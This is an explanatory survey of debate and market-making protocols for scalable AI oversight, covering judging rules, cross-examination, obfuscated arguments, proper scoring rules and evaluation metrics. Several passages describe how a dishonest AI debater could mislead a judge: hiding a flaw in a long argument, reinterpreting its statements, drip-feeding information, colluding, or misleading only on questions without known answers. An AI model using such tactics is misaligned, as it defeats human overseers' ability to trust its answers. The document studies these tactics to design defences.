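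Demski also worried about debaters who know when the debate will end. In the last round, they can make claims that nobody has time to criticise. In the round before that, they can make claims that take two rounds to criticise, and so on back to the start. Demski suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance after every round, so that every claim gets the same expected scrutiny. Under Christiano's rule, the debate has a fixed length and the judge trusts late claims less.

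### Pinning down a dishonest debater

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed rules of this kind at OpenAI in late 2019 and described them in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). People who understood a set of tricky physics problems debated the answers before human judges who did not. One problem asks how the water level changes as a floating ice cube with a big pocket of air inside melts, and the answer is that it stays the same. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

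Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could avoid the weak part of an argument and keep repeating the persuasive part. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest side pretended not to understand the question and replied with one of its own. Barnes and colleagues therefore forced the debaters to narrow the dispute:

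1. Both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four supporting claims. With the statement it supports, each argument may have at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. The next round deals with only one of the challenged objections. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which one.
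5. When the rounds run out, or nobody challenges an objection, the judge decides the last dispute. That decision settles the whole debate.

If the debate stops early because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge applies a cautious form of Christiano's assumption. The judge treats each conceded objection as more likely valid than not, and assumes the other claims have no obvious flaw that a debater could have pointed out. Barnes and colleagues also told judges that exactly one debater was trying to be truthful, which a judge of two trained AI systems could not be sure of.

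Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity a bigger problem. Nobody can define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, and the dishonest debater could reinterpret an earlier statement when challenged. For example, a debater might say that the bubble makes the ice "lighter", and later decide whether that meant lighter in total or lighter for its size. Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was just after making a statement, before it knew which meaning would be convenient. The questioner can ask several copies and show the judge any answer that contradicts what the opponent says now. This is easy to arrange with AI debaters, and the researchers approximated it for human debaters, in one version by using teams of two.

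Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. They also proved that, in theory, it extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Under cross-examination, the dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest debater a fixed account to attack, or risk a contradiction.

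### How few bits the judge has to read

If debaters can always narrow a dispute to one small point, the judge may need to read very little of the transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question's input and the transcript together, that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict.

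In a related form of cross-examination, the judge has to read only a few bits. Suppose the question is what a logic circuit with 1,024 gates outputs for a given input. Alice writes down the value of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, at least one gate's value does not follow from the gate's two inputs, and Bob names that gate, which takes ten bits. The judge reads those ten bits, the value Alice gave for the gate and the values of its two inputs, for a total of 13 bits. A circuit with s gates requires at most log₂ s + 3 bits, so a circuit with a billion gates needs about 33.

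Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to any question that debate can settle with a judge who does a reasonable amount of computation. The debaters first hold their debate as usual. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the computation the judge would have done to reach a verdict, and Bob points to any mistake. The judge checks only one step of that computation. This takes a number of queries proportional to log n for an input of n bits, and it works for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint for each input length.

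This is close to the best possible result. If the answer can depend on every bit of the input, the judge needs at least log n queries, and choosing bits at random lowers this minimum by at most three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits therefore needs only about 20 queries. That figure applies to problems whose circuits are about as large as the input. If the judge's computation took n³ gates, their formula would still give only about 63 queries.

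The judge in this theorem is a fixed, deterministic procedure that everyone knows and that never misreads a bit, but Alice could not write out a human judge's reasoning as a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges and human values among their open problems. They also assume all-powerful debaters, so Bob always finds any mistake Alice makes.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

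Real debaters do not always find the flaw in an opponent's argument. In their physics debates, Barnes and colleagues recognised that a dishonest debater could make an argument so large that neither side understood all of it. The honest debater may know that the argument is flawed because its conclusion is false, but not know where the flaw is. Later work calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

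Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 plausible steps. The conclusion depends on all 100, and exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Under Christiano's rule, if Bob challenges nothing, the judge assumes that Alice could have defended every step, so Alice wins. If he challenges a step at random, he has a 99% chance of picking a true one, in which case Alice defends it and wins the whole debate. Even if the debate were repeated, Bob would need 69 independent attempts for an even chance of hitting the false step at least once.

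Cross-examination doesn't solve this. It exposes debaters who change their position, but Alice doesn't need to change hers. Copies of Alice can all give the same answers about every step, and none of them knows which step is false.

A judge who rejects every long argument that nobody has fully checked will punish honest debaters too, because a true conclusion may also depend on 100 steps. Accepting all such arguments would reward lying. The judge can't tell the sound arguments from the flawed ones unless the debate protocol provides more information about where the errors might be.

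It is hard to tell from experiments so far how often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice. Irving has said that the studies done since the original proposal have been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem, and he hopes to build datasets that test for it directly. Obfuscated arguments are unlikely to arise in a debate about a short story, where either side can quote the decisive passage.

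### Betting on the steps instead of naming the false one

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, responds by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true, instead of having to name a false one. Alice then chooses one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that claim until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to decide.

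A simplified payoff for a single round shows why this helps. Suppose Alice says whether Bob's probability for a step is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right and loses it if she is wrong. In the argument with 100 steps, Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true. These estimates imply one false step on average, so they are consistent with a false conclusion. If Alice picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low, she has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99. Her expected gain from an obfuscated argument is therefore zero, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

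The same payoff causes trouble for an honest Alice whose 100 steps are all true. If Bob gives each step a 99% probability, she can correctly say that this is too low for any of them, but she gains only 0.01. Bob's slight doubts about each step add up to serious doubt about the whole argument, and he loses almost nothing by raising them. The protocol therefore works only for questions with stable arguments, in which small errors about individual claims cannot overturn the conclusion.

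Suppose instead that a conclusion needs only a majority of the evidence, and two thirds of the evidence truly supports it. To make the conclusion doubtful, Bob has to lower the expected share of supporting evidence from two thirds to one half, which means lowering his probabilities for the supporting items from 100% to 75% on average. Alice can choose an item that he has lowered at least that far and gain 0.25 or more, a much clearer reward for being right.

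Alice must also know how to answer her own smaller claims correctly. Irving calls this requirement A-provability and stresses that stability means little without it. With enough algebra, one can rewrite a problem to have plenty of independent evidence, which makes it look stable even if Alice cannot work out what that evidence shows.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes two further limits of the guarantee. The guarantee holds on average over a collection of questions, so the debate may still fail on a particular one. It also says only that, for each dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has some strategy that beats it. Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on what Alice does, so training has to find a good reply to each new kind of lie.

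### Requiring arguments that tolerate mistakes

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same stable problems without Bob's probabilities. Alice again divides her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues with that claim.

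In the paper's example, an AI agent has written a social science study. Alice defends one of its statistical assumptions by claiming that most published papers on the subject, two thirds of them, are correct and support it. If no more than half actually do, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support, which is at least a quarter of the papers she counted. Bob then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim if he picks one of her supporting papers at random, even without knowing which claims are false.

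If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single wrong one would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance could be as low as 1 in 50. The protocol lets him reject this argument as too sensitive. The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. To compute it, Bob gives each smaller claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the claims. If Bob uses the weights that give this total and picks one claim with probability proportional to its weight, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ whenever Alice's conclusion is false.

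Each further level of debate can reduce Bob's chance of exposing a lie by up to a factor of ρ, so after d levels his chance is at least 1/ρ^d. The table applies this bound to a debate with three levels.

| Argument at each level | ρ | Debates needed on average to expose a lie, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all the evidence in favour | 2 | 8 |
| Majority vote, two thirds in favour | 4 | 64 |
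| Majority vote, 50 of 99 items in favour | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 steps must hold | 99 | 970,299 |

The last row is the obfuscated argument again. The number in that row equals the total number of claims at the bottom of the tree, so random sampling takes no less work than checking them all. The protocol sets a limit on ρ in advance, and Alice loses if she exceeds it.

Under these rules, an honest Alice wins whatever Bob does, provided she can solve every smaller problem and has a decomposition that stays within the limit. If she answers falsely, Bob can expose her with near certainty, whatever she does, by following the sampling procedure in enough repeated debates. Honesty is therefore each side's best strategy on every question, which is a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate offers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that this should also make training more stable, because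 neither debater has to keep adapting to the other.

Under this restriction, a true claim loses if its only known support is a long chain of steps that must all be correct. Many mathematical proofs have that form. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends the restriction for questions that involve fuzzy human judgment, where an argument that fails after one small mistake deserves suspicion anyway. That seems right for weighing the research literature, but the protocol avoids fragile arguments without helping anyone judge them.

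The theorem treats the judge as an oracle whose answers count as the truth. A real judge sometimes makes mistakes, and repeating the debate makes at least one mistake more likely. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob needs about 290 debates for a 99% chance of exposing a lie. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims at random, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of those debates. The judge would then need many more debates to compare how often she loses with how often a liar would.

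*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which means it can ask the judge questions but cannot examine the judge's reasoning. The proof lets Bob and the judge cooperate, see the whole tree of claims and choose each question based on earlier answers. Even then, some set of changed answers would reverse the conclusion, and any single question has on average at most a 1 in ρ^d chance of checking an answer in that set. In the example with 64, they need at least 58 questions to be right 95% of the time.

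The lower bound of ρ^d does not contradict the 20 or so bits that Brown-Cohen and colleagues need, because it also counts the questions that Bob must ask to find the error. Their all-powerful Bob already knows where the error is and only has to point the judge to it. An earlier protocol called doubly-efficient debate asks the human judge only one question, but the debaters' work still grows with the full size of the tree, which is nearly a million claims in the example with 99 branches and three levels.

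A better protocol would have to drop one of these assumptions. It might let Bob exploit the fact that Alice's computing power is also limited. Or it might use the details of how the judge reasons, as some classical proof systems do with the computations they verify. That would require something like the source code of human judgment, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls it implausible that those methods will carry over.

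## Paying for a correct belief in the judge

Even the most careful judging rules reward debaters according to the verdict. A designer who knows the true answers can base rewards on the truth instead. Let q be the judge's final credence in the true answer, whichever debater defends it. A score is knowledge-based if it improves as q rises. The designer can use such a score to reward the judge, to give both debaters the same reward, or to reward one debater according to how its speech changes the judge's belief.

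### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Some payment formulas reward judges for misreporting their credences. Suppose a judge thinks A is right with probability 70% and earns the credence they reported for the true answer. On average, reporting 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 100% earns 0.70, so the judge does better by pretending to be certain.

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report gives the best expected score. Two common examples are the log score, log q, where higher is better, and the Brier score, (1 − q)², where lower is better. Here q is the probability the judge gave to the correct side.

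| Credence in the true answer | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 75% | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 40% | −0.92 | 0.36 |
| 10% | −2.30 | 0.81 |
| 1% | −4.61 | 0.98 |

These log scores use natural logarithms. Base 2 would make every figure about 1.44 times as large, without changing which report is best.

Under the log score, a judge who believes 70% expects −0.61 from reporting 70%, −0.69 from reporting 50% and −0.76 from reporting 90%. The expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.21, 0.25 and 0.25. Under both rules, the judge expects the best score from reporting their actual belief. The Brier score is at worst 1, but the log score has no lower limit, so a judge who gives the true answer almost no chance in one debate can lose more than they gained over many good ones.

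### Charging the judge for another round

In their experiment with human debaters, Michael and colleagues gave each judge a score of log₂ q − 0.05t, where q is the probability the judge finally gave to the true answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. A judge who continues twice and ends at 90% for the true answer scores −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. The deduction for extra rounds does not depend on the final report, so judges still get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

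Without a penalty for each round, the judge could keep asking until the debaters had quoted the whole story, and the information gap would disappear. Each round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story, so reading all of it would take about 55 rounds. The judge would lose 2.75 points that way, but only one point by reporting 50% at the start.

Michael and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.05 per round so that a judge at 90% would gain from continuing if their confidence rose by as little as two percentage points. But the next round may also lower the judge's confidence. If a judge at 90% expects to end the round at either 85% or 95%, with equal probability, the expected score rises by only 0.02, so stopping is better. If the two possibilities are 80% and 100%, it rises by 0.11, so continuing is better. In practice, judges often stopped too early, perhaps because another round also took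 time and effort.

The debaters did not pay this charge, because it might have led a debater who expected to lose to argue badly and end the debate sooner. Each debater earned the log of the judge's credence in their own side, so the one defending the true answer earned log₂ q, the same as the judge's score before the charge. The judge and that debater therefore both earned more when the judge put more credence in the true answer, and only the debater defending the wrong answer had reason to mislead the judge.

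### Paying both debaters for the judge's accuracy

A designer could remove that reason by giving both debaters a score equal to the log of q. Suppose the true answer is A and the judge would have ended at 75% for A, but debater B makes a misleading speech that lowers this to 40%.

| | Without the speech | With the speech | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater A's credence payoff | 0.75 | 0.40 | −0.35 |
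| Debater B's credence payoff | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| Shared log score, paid to each debater | −0.29 | −0.92 | −0.63 |

Debater B gains from the speech under win-based scoring but loses as much as A does under the shared score. Debater A wants the judge to believe A under both schemes, though the log score makes A more cautious about gambles. The schemes therefore differ mainly in how they reward the wrong side. A debater on the wrong side who knows the truth gets the highest shared score by conceding and revealing any evidence for A.

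If B is unsure, the shared score rewards B for conveying its doubts accurately. When B gives A an 80% chance of being right, B's expected log score is highest if the judge ends at 80% for A. Under plain credence, B would still try to push the judge as far toward B as possible. The shared score also removes the incentive to collude that debaters have when each is scored by the log of the judge's credence in its own side, because leaving the judge at 50% now lowers both debaters' scores.

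But a debater who gains nothing by attacking a true answer may stop testing it. Debater A could then give careless reasons, and the judge might start accepting A's answers because B agrees with them. If A and B are copies of one model, they may share a mistake, and neither would have an incentive to look for objections to an answer they both believe.

Economists have a related argument for hiring opponents. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered an employer who pays people to look for the pros and cons of a decision. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy* that the employer can't verify the information well enough to pay for it directly, so pay has to depend on the decision. Suppose each search finds evidence half the time, and a single agent earns a fee only if the evidence tips the decision in either direction. The agent earns the fee half the time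 by searching one side, and no more often by searching both, because a pro and a con cancel out. The second search takes effort without raising the agent's expected pay. Hiring two advocates, each paid when the decision goes their way, avoids this problem.

Beniers and colleagues add that once one advocate has found evidence, the other will keep searching only if they are also rewarded for returning the decision to the status quo. Scoring by plain credence gives debaters this incentive, because a debater who brings the judge's credence in their side from 20% back to 50% scores higher even without winning.

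The economists' argument is about the effort of searching for information, and it applies most directly when nobody can check that information. With an answer key, a designer can reward accuracy, but if the debaters share a score, B still has little reason to look for flaws in an answer that B already accepts. One solution, which Michael and colleagues used, is to give the judge a knowledge-based score and have the debaters compete to win.

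### When there is no answer key

The more serious objection is that q depends on the true answer, and debate is meant for questions whose answers the supervisor doesn't know. A designer could reward debaters for giving the judge correct beliefs on questions with known answers, and hope that they behave the same way on the rest. But the known questions are probably easier, since people have already settled them. A capable model might also recognise them, and inform the judge on those questions while misleading the judge on others.

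Questions with known answers may be safer for training judges than for training debaters. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every debate so that they could learn from their mistakes. They noted that debates between AI systems won't always have such feedback. Judges trained this way could then decide debates on open questions, where the debaters compete to win, but this depends on the misleading arguments there being similar enough to the ones the judges saw in training.

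Using the judge's confidence in place of the truth would reward false certainty. If a misleading speech moves the judge from 75% for the true answer to 90% for the false one, the log score the judge expects rises from −0.56 to −0.33, but the actual score falls from −0.29 to −2.30.

This can happen even when every statement is true. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who thinks an event has a 10% chance. One fact raises this to 40%, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, brings it down to 20%. The seller knows both. If the buyer values the information by the belief they hold just after hearing it, the first fact alone is worth an expected 0.31 on the log score, while both together are worth 0.04, so the seller does better by withholding the second. But someone who knows both facts can calculate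 that hearing only the first lowers the buyer's expected score by 0.05 compared with hearing neither.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that scores forecasts against a better-informed forecast instead of the true outcome. People forecast one after another, each seeing all earlier forecasts, and the market has a fixed probability of closing after each one. Earlier forecasters are then paid according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, judged against the last forecast. If someone moves the forecast from 50% to 60% and the last one is 80%, that person earns about 0.10 on the log score. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because they are too close to the end to be scored fairly.

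Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, under assumptions that are hard to meet in a debate. The forecasters must start from the same beliefs and reason perfectly about probabilities, and their evidence must be independent given the truth. Two debaters with the same training who have read the same text don't have independent evidence. If the last forecaster makes the same mistake as the others, the market will pay them for agreeing with the mistaken forecast.

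### Paying for a change of mind

Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* proposes a way to hire an expert who has real, checkable evidence but may show only part of it. The buyer pays the expert each time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. If the buyer is about to end the period with the wrong conclusion, the expert can earn one more payment by revealing the remaining evidence, so the expert's best strategy leaves the buyer with the right one. A buyer could cheat by refusing to admit a change of mind. Grace suggested preventing this by having the buyer commit to acting, or betting, on their stated belief when the period ends.

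This scheme rewards the expert for revealing information gradually. An expert with six facts, each strong enough to change the judge's mind, could present them one at a time, alternating between facts for and against, and collect up to six payments. Presenting them together would earn at most one. Christiano eventually rejected the scheme because an expert who plans ahead would split the information into ever smaller pieces.

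Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, developed a similar idea as an alternative to debate. It uses two AI models, a predictor and an adversary. In the version for yes-or-no questions, training works as follows:

1. The predictor estimates how likely a human judge is to answer yes after seeing all the arguments.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to move the judge as far as possible from that estimate.
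3. The predictor sees the argument and makes a new estimate, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

After training, users consult the predictor and discard the adversary.

The name comes from a comparison with a prediction market, where the predictor sets the price and the adversary trades against it. Suppose a share pays $1 if the judge says yes and costs 40 cents, because the estimated chance of a yes is 40%. A trader with an argument that would raise the chance to 60% can buy 2.5 shares for $1, reveal the argument, and then hold shares worth $1.50. A trader with an argument in the other direction could profit by betting on no. A stable price therefore suggests that no available argument would move the judge much further.

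In the earlier example, B's misleading speech lowers the judge's credence in A from 75% to 40%. If a good reply would bring it back to 75%, a well-trained predictor accounts for that reply and keeps its estimate at 75%. The adversary then gains nothing from the speech, even though it would fool the judge for a while. If the speech does lower the predictor's estimate, the adversary can gain in the next round by exposing its own trick. To make tricks easier to expose, Hubinger proposes adding cross-examination, in which the adversary questions an earlier copy of itself.

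Training rewards the predictor for forecasting what the judge will end up believing and never uses the true answer, so a correct forecast is only as reliable as the judge. Hubinger accepts that people might find false arguments more convincing than true ones, and that market making shares this weakness with debate. One possible advantage of market making is that the adversary can argue for any position that would change the judge's belief, whereas a debate usually covers only two.

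The adversary must also be myopic, meaning it optimizes only its reward for the current step. Otherwise it could release information slowly, like Grace's expert. Hubinger thinks this kind of myopia is easier to check than the kind debate needs. A debater has to plan within a debate but not across debates, so an overseer must find out how far ahead it plans. For market making, the overseer only has to detect whether the model plans ahead at all. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, allows for agents that can't see earlier information, to prevent long-term manipulation.

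A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that market making needs much longer arguments than debate does. Suppose the judge must add up 1,024 numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, the two sides can keep halving the dispute, as in the prime-counting example, until they reach a single number after ten steps. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust the adversary's total for half the list, so the adversary must go through about a thousand additions. The adversary could cite the predictor's own totals instead, but the judge can't check those either.

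Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) extend market making to decisions with more than two options. Copies of an AI model take turns adding information, and after each contribution a person notes what they would decide. The person works out the rewards only once no copy has anything worth adding, using everything they have learned. In the example with the two facts, the copy that gave only the first one would lose about 0.05, and the copy that added the context would earn about 0.09. In equilibrium, the first copy gives the most valuable information that no copy could earn a reward by correcting, and the others stay silent. The number of copies has to stay open, because a fixed group could collude.

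The rewards can still discourage correct arguments when information is expensive. In another of their examples, a correct argument and its misleading rebuttal are both cheap, but answering the rebuttal costs 100 times as much as the decision is worth. The first copy will then withhold the correct argument, because defending it would cost more than it would earn.

### Counting wrong answers during training

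Most theorems about debate assume that the debaters already know how the judge will rule. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, drop this assumption and ask how many wrong answers the debaters give while they learn. In each round, one debater, the Proposer, answers a question. The Proposer and an opponent, the Responder, then exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the true answer. A mistake is a round in which the Proposer's answer is false, even if it wins the verdict.

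Debaters who only try to limit their worst-case losses can go on making mistakes forever. Lechner and colleagues show this with an example in which the same question, with two possible answers, comes up in every round. The Proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The good argument always leads to a verdict for the true answer, while the bad one leads to whatever verdict the Responder says. At first, the Proposer doesn't know which argument is good.

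The Proposer may use the good argument with the true answer every time, so in the worst case the Responder loses every round, whatever it does. A Responder that tries to minimise its worst-case loss therefore has no reason to object and can simply always agree. The Proposer has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with the false answer and the bad argument. If the Responder agrees, the Proposer wins and keeps making the same choice. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected number of mistakes is therefore at least 250.

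If the Responder instead minimises regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided, it objects in every round, and the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before finding the right combination. Lechner and colleagues prove more generally that the number of mistakes never exceeds the two debaters' combined regret, because whenever the Proposer is wrong, at least one of them has lost a round it could have won. This supports the worry about shared scores, since an opponent who agrees can leave a false answer in place.

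Lechner and colleagues also compare opposed debaters with cooperative ones, who jointly try to make as few mistakes as possible. In their second example, the judge's first verdict reveals the answer to one easy question, whatever the debaters argue. The answers to all the other questions are already known, but the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments the judge will accept to win each verdict. It can expect to lose half of those rounds, so a strategy counts as optimal in the worst case if it loses no more than half of all rounds.

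A Proposer who tosses a coin whenever the easy question comes up meets this standard, but will be wrong about half the time if that is the only question that comes up. Cooperative debaters make at most one mistake, which Lechner and colleagues take as a reason to explore training with cooperating debaters. But a Proposer who remembers the first verdict also meets the standard and makes at most one mistake, so in this example opposition between the debaters allows the failure but doesn't cause it.

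It is also unclear how to train cooperative debaters. The theory assumes that they want to avoid mistakes, but the true answers stay hidden, so nobody can count the mistakes and reward the debaters for making fewer. The theory does give a limit on how well any such pair could do. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, d, as the number of mistakes that the best cooperative debaters who don't randomise would make on the worst possible series of questions. It depends on which kinds of judge the debaters consider possible and how long each debate lasts.

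When a judge sometimes gives the wrong verdict, the debaters can make more mistakes than the judge does. In one example, cooperative debaters who may randomise make fewer than nine mistakes on average with a reliable judge, however long training lasts. If the judge gives an average of 100 wrong verdicts, they can expect to make at least 150 mistakes. In general, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, and Lechner and colleagues give a method that keeps the average number of mistakes to at most 16 × k × d. The learner's error rate in debate may therefore stay several times higher than the judge's, whereas in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, it can eventually fall to the rate of wrong labels.

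### Advisers with different biases

A user might also get good advice from systems that aren't rewarded for accuracy, if they are biased in different directions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI advisers, each built by a drug company. Each adviser's goal combines the patient's recovery with a bonus if the doctor prescribes its company's drug. With two companies and equal bonuses, the average of the advisers' goals is the patient's benefit plus half a bonus, whichever drug the doctor chooses. The half bonus therefore doesn't affect how the drugs compare, and the average ranks them by the patient's benefit, which is the doctor's own goal.

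Collina and colleagues assume more generally that some weighted average of the advisers' goals is close to the user's own. They prove that if one perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best decision, the user also reaches it in every equilibrium among the biased advisers. They prove similar but approximate results for a user who answers the advisers straightforwardly and sometimes chooses imperfectly, and for a user who tests all the advisers and then uses only the best one.

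These advisers' biases have to offset each other, but the advisers don't need opposite goals, as debaters do. If the doctor could also prescribe no drug, the bonuses would no longer cancel out. Each company gains only from its own drug, so the average would add half a bonus to each drug and nothing to the option of no drug, which would tilt the advice toward prescribing. Two debaters made from the same model could have the same problem, since they would probably share most of their biases.

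## Scoring the protocol by judge accuracy or by the honest side's advantage

Payoffs for debaters and judges apply to one debate at a time. To find out whether debate works as supervision, or which version works best, researchers need a score for the whole protocol. Most experiments use judge accuracy. Sudhir and colleagues argue that researchers should instead measure how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth.

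### The case for judge accuracy

If debate supplies the reward in training, every wrong verdict rewards a false answer. A protocol with more accurate verdicts should give a better training signal, and Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study used judge accuracy as a proxy for the quality of that signal. Accurate verdicts are also useful even when no model is being trained. Khan and colleagues suggest that non-experts could use debate to label answers to questions beyond their knowledge.

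Judge accuracy is easy to interpret because guessing gives 50%, and the accuracy of a judge who has read the source text gives a rough ceiling. Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling for their questions by asking debaters after each debate whether the official answer was correct. The debaters doubted enough of the official answers that even a perfect reader would probably score only about 92.5%.

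### A judge who believes everything

A judge's accuracy depends on the AI system's honesty as well as on the protocol. In OpenTrust, a protocol invented to show this, the AI chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. When Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore give an accuracy above 90%, which few protocols with a weak judge could beat. With a model that always lied, OpenTrust's accuracy would be zero.

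A less extreme judge can cause the same problem. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the strong model chose the right answer to 88% of questions about a source text, so a judge who always agreed with it would be 88% accurate. A more careful judge who accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones would be only 86.4% accurate, even though, of the two, only the careful judge gives the model any reason to be truthful.

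The experiment showed a similar pattern. On these questions, judges were more accurate in open consultancy, where a single AI chooses its side and has no opponent, than in open debate. But when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in open debate. Someone comparing only overall accuracy would therefore prefer open consultancy, even though it lets more false answers through.

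Most debate experiments assign sides at random. This makes OpenTrust's flaw obvious, because a judge who believes everything is then right only half the time. The example is therefore mainly an objection to experiments in which the AI chooses which side to argue.

### Why consultancy with a random side is easy to beat

When consultants are assigned sides at random, half of them defend a wrong answer unopposed, which is a problem for comparing consultancy with debate. Sudhir and colleagues therefore think debate's advantage over consultancy shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They consider this worth knowing, but not enough to identify the best protocol.

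Kenton and colleagues agreed in 2024 that consultancy was probably a weak baseline. They wrote that the evidence for debate would be stronger if it made judges much more accurate than they were working alone, or as accurate as judges who read the source text, but they found neither result.

Comparing a protocol with the judge working alone is also unfair when the source text is hidden from the judge, but Sudhir and colleagues see a more general problem. Protocols differ in how much information and reasoning they give the judge, and there is no obvious way to correct an accuracy figure for that.

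Open consultancy doesn't force the AI to argue for a wrong answer, but its accuracy again depends on how truthful current models are. The experimenter who replied to Roger's post on *Open consultancy* recommended comparing it with a debate in which the AI also chooses its side. This comparison is fairer, but both accuracies would still depend on the model's choices.

### How much the truth pays

The agent score difference is an AI's score when it argues for the true answer minus its score when it argues for the false one. Researchers run the protocol twice on the same question, once with the AI on each side. Each time, the AI's score is the log of the judge's credence in the answer it defended. This measure doesn't require any assumption about which side the AI would choose.

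In an example from Sudhir and colleagues, the judge ends with 80% credence in the agent's answer when it is true and 60% when it is false. The difference in score is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29, using natural logarithms. The lie is fairly convincing, but the truth earns a higher score, so training would push the agent toward the truth. The table compares this example with three other cases.

| Protocol | Credence in the AI's answer when it is true | Credence in the AI's answer when it is false | Agent score difference |
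|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Consultancy | 80% | 60% | 0.29 |
| Judge alone, 70% sure of the true answer | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Debate, judge ends 80% sure of the true answer | 80% | 20% | 1.39 |

When the judge works alone, the AI's score depends on how closely it agrees with what the judge already thinks. Sudhir and colleagues liken this to supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers that people supply. Scoring the AI this way lets them compare debate with a judge working alone even when debaters have extra information, because they are comparing the incentive each protocol gives the AI to be truthful.

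In simultaneous debate between identical debaters, one debate gives both scores, because the judge reads the same two arguments whichever copy the researchers treat as the agent. If p is the judge's credence in the true answer, the copy defending that answer scores log p and the other scores log (1 − p). The difference, log (p / (1 − p)), is positive whenever the judge favours the true answer and grows as p rises, so it contains the same information as p.

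In consultancy, the AI's two scores come from separate conversations, so the judge's credences need not add up to one. In the example with 80% and 60%, the judge sides with the consultant both times and is right only once. Judge accuracy is therefore 50%, no better than guessing, but the agent score difference is positive.

The two measures diverge here because the agent's score depends on the judge's confidence. If the agent instead earned one point whenever the judge accepted its answer, either measure could be calculated from the other. For a judge who accepts a share a of true answers and a share b of false ones, the agent score difference would be a − b, and judge accuracy with evenly assigned sides would be 1/2 + (a − b)/2.

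In 2024, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues each ran every consultancy question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one. Their accuracy figures for consultancy therefore reflected how much more often honest consultants persuaded the judge than dishonest ones did. The criticism of judge accuracy is more convincing for experiments that let the AI choose its side, and for training rewards that depend on the judge's confidence.

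### Predicting what happens with stronger debaters

An agent score difference measured on current models may not hold for more capable ones. Sudhir and colleagues therefore also calculate an expected agent score, meant to measure how well an agent gets the judge to agree with it. This score is the average of the agent's scores for the true and false answers, weighted by how often the agent would argue for each.

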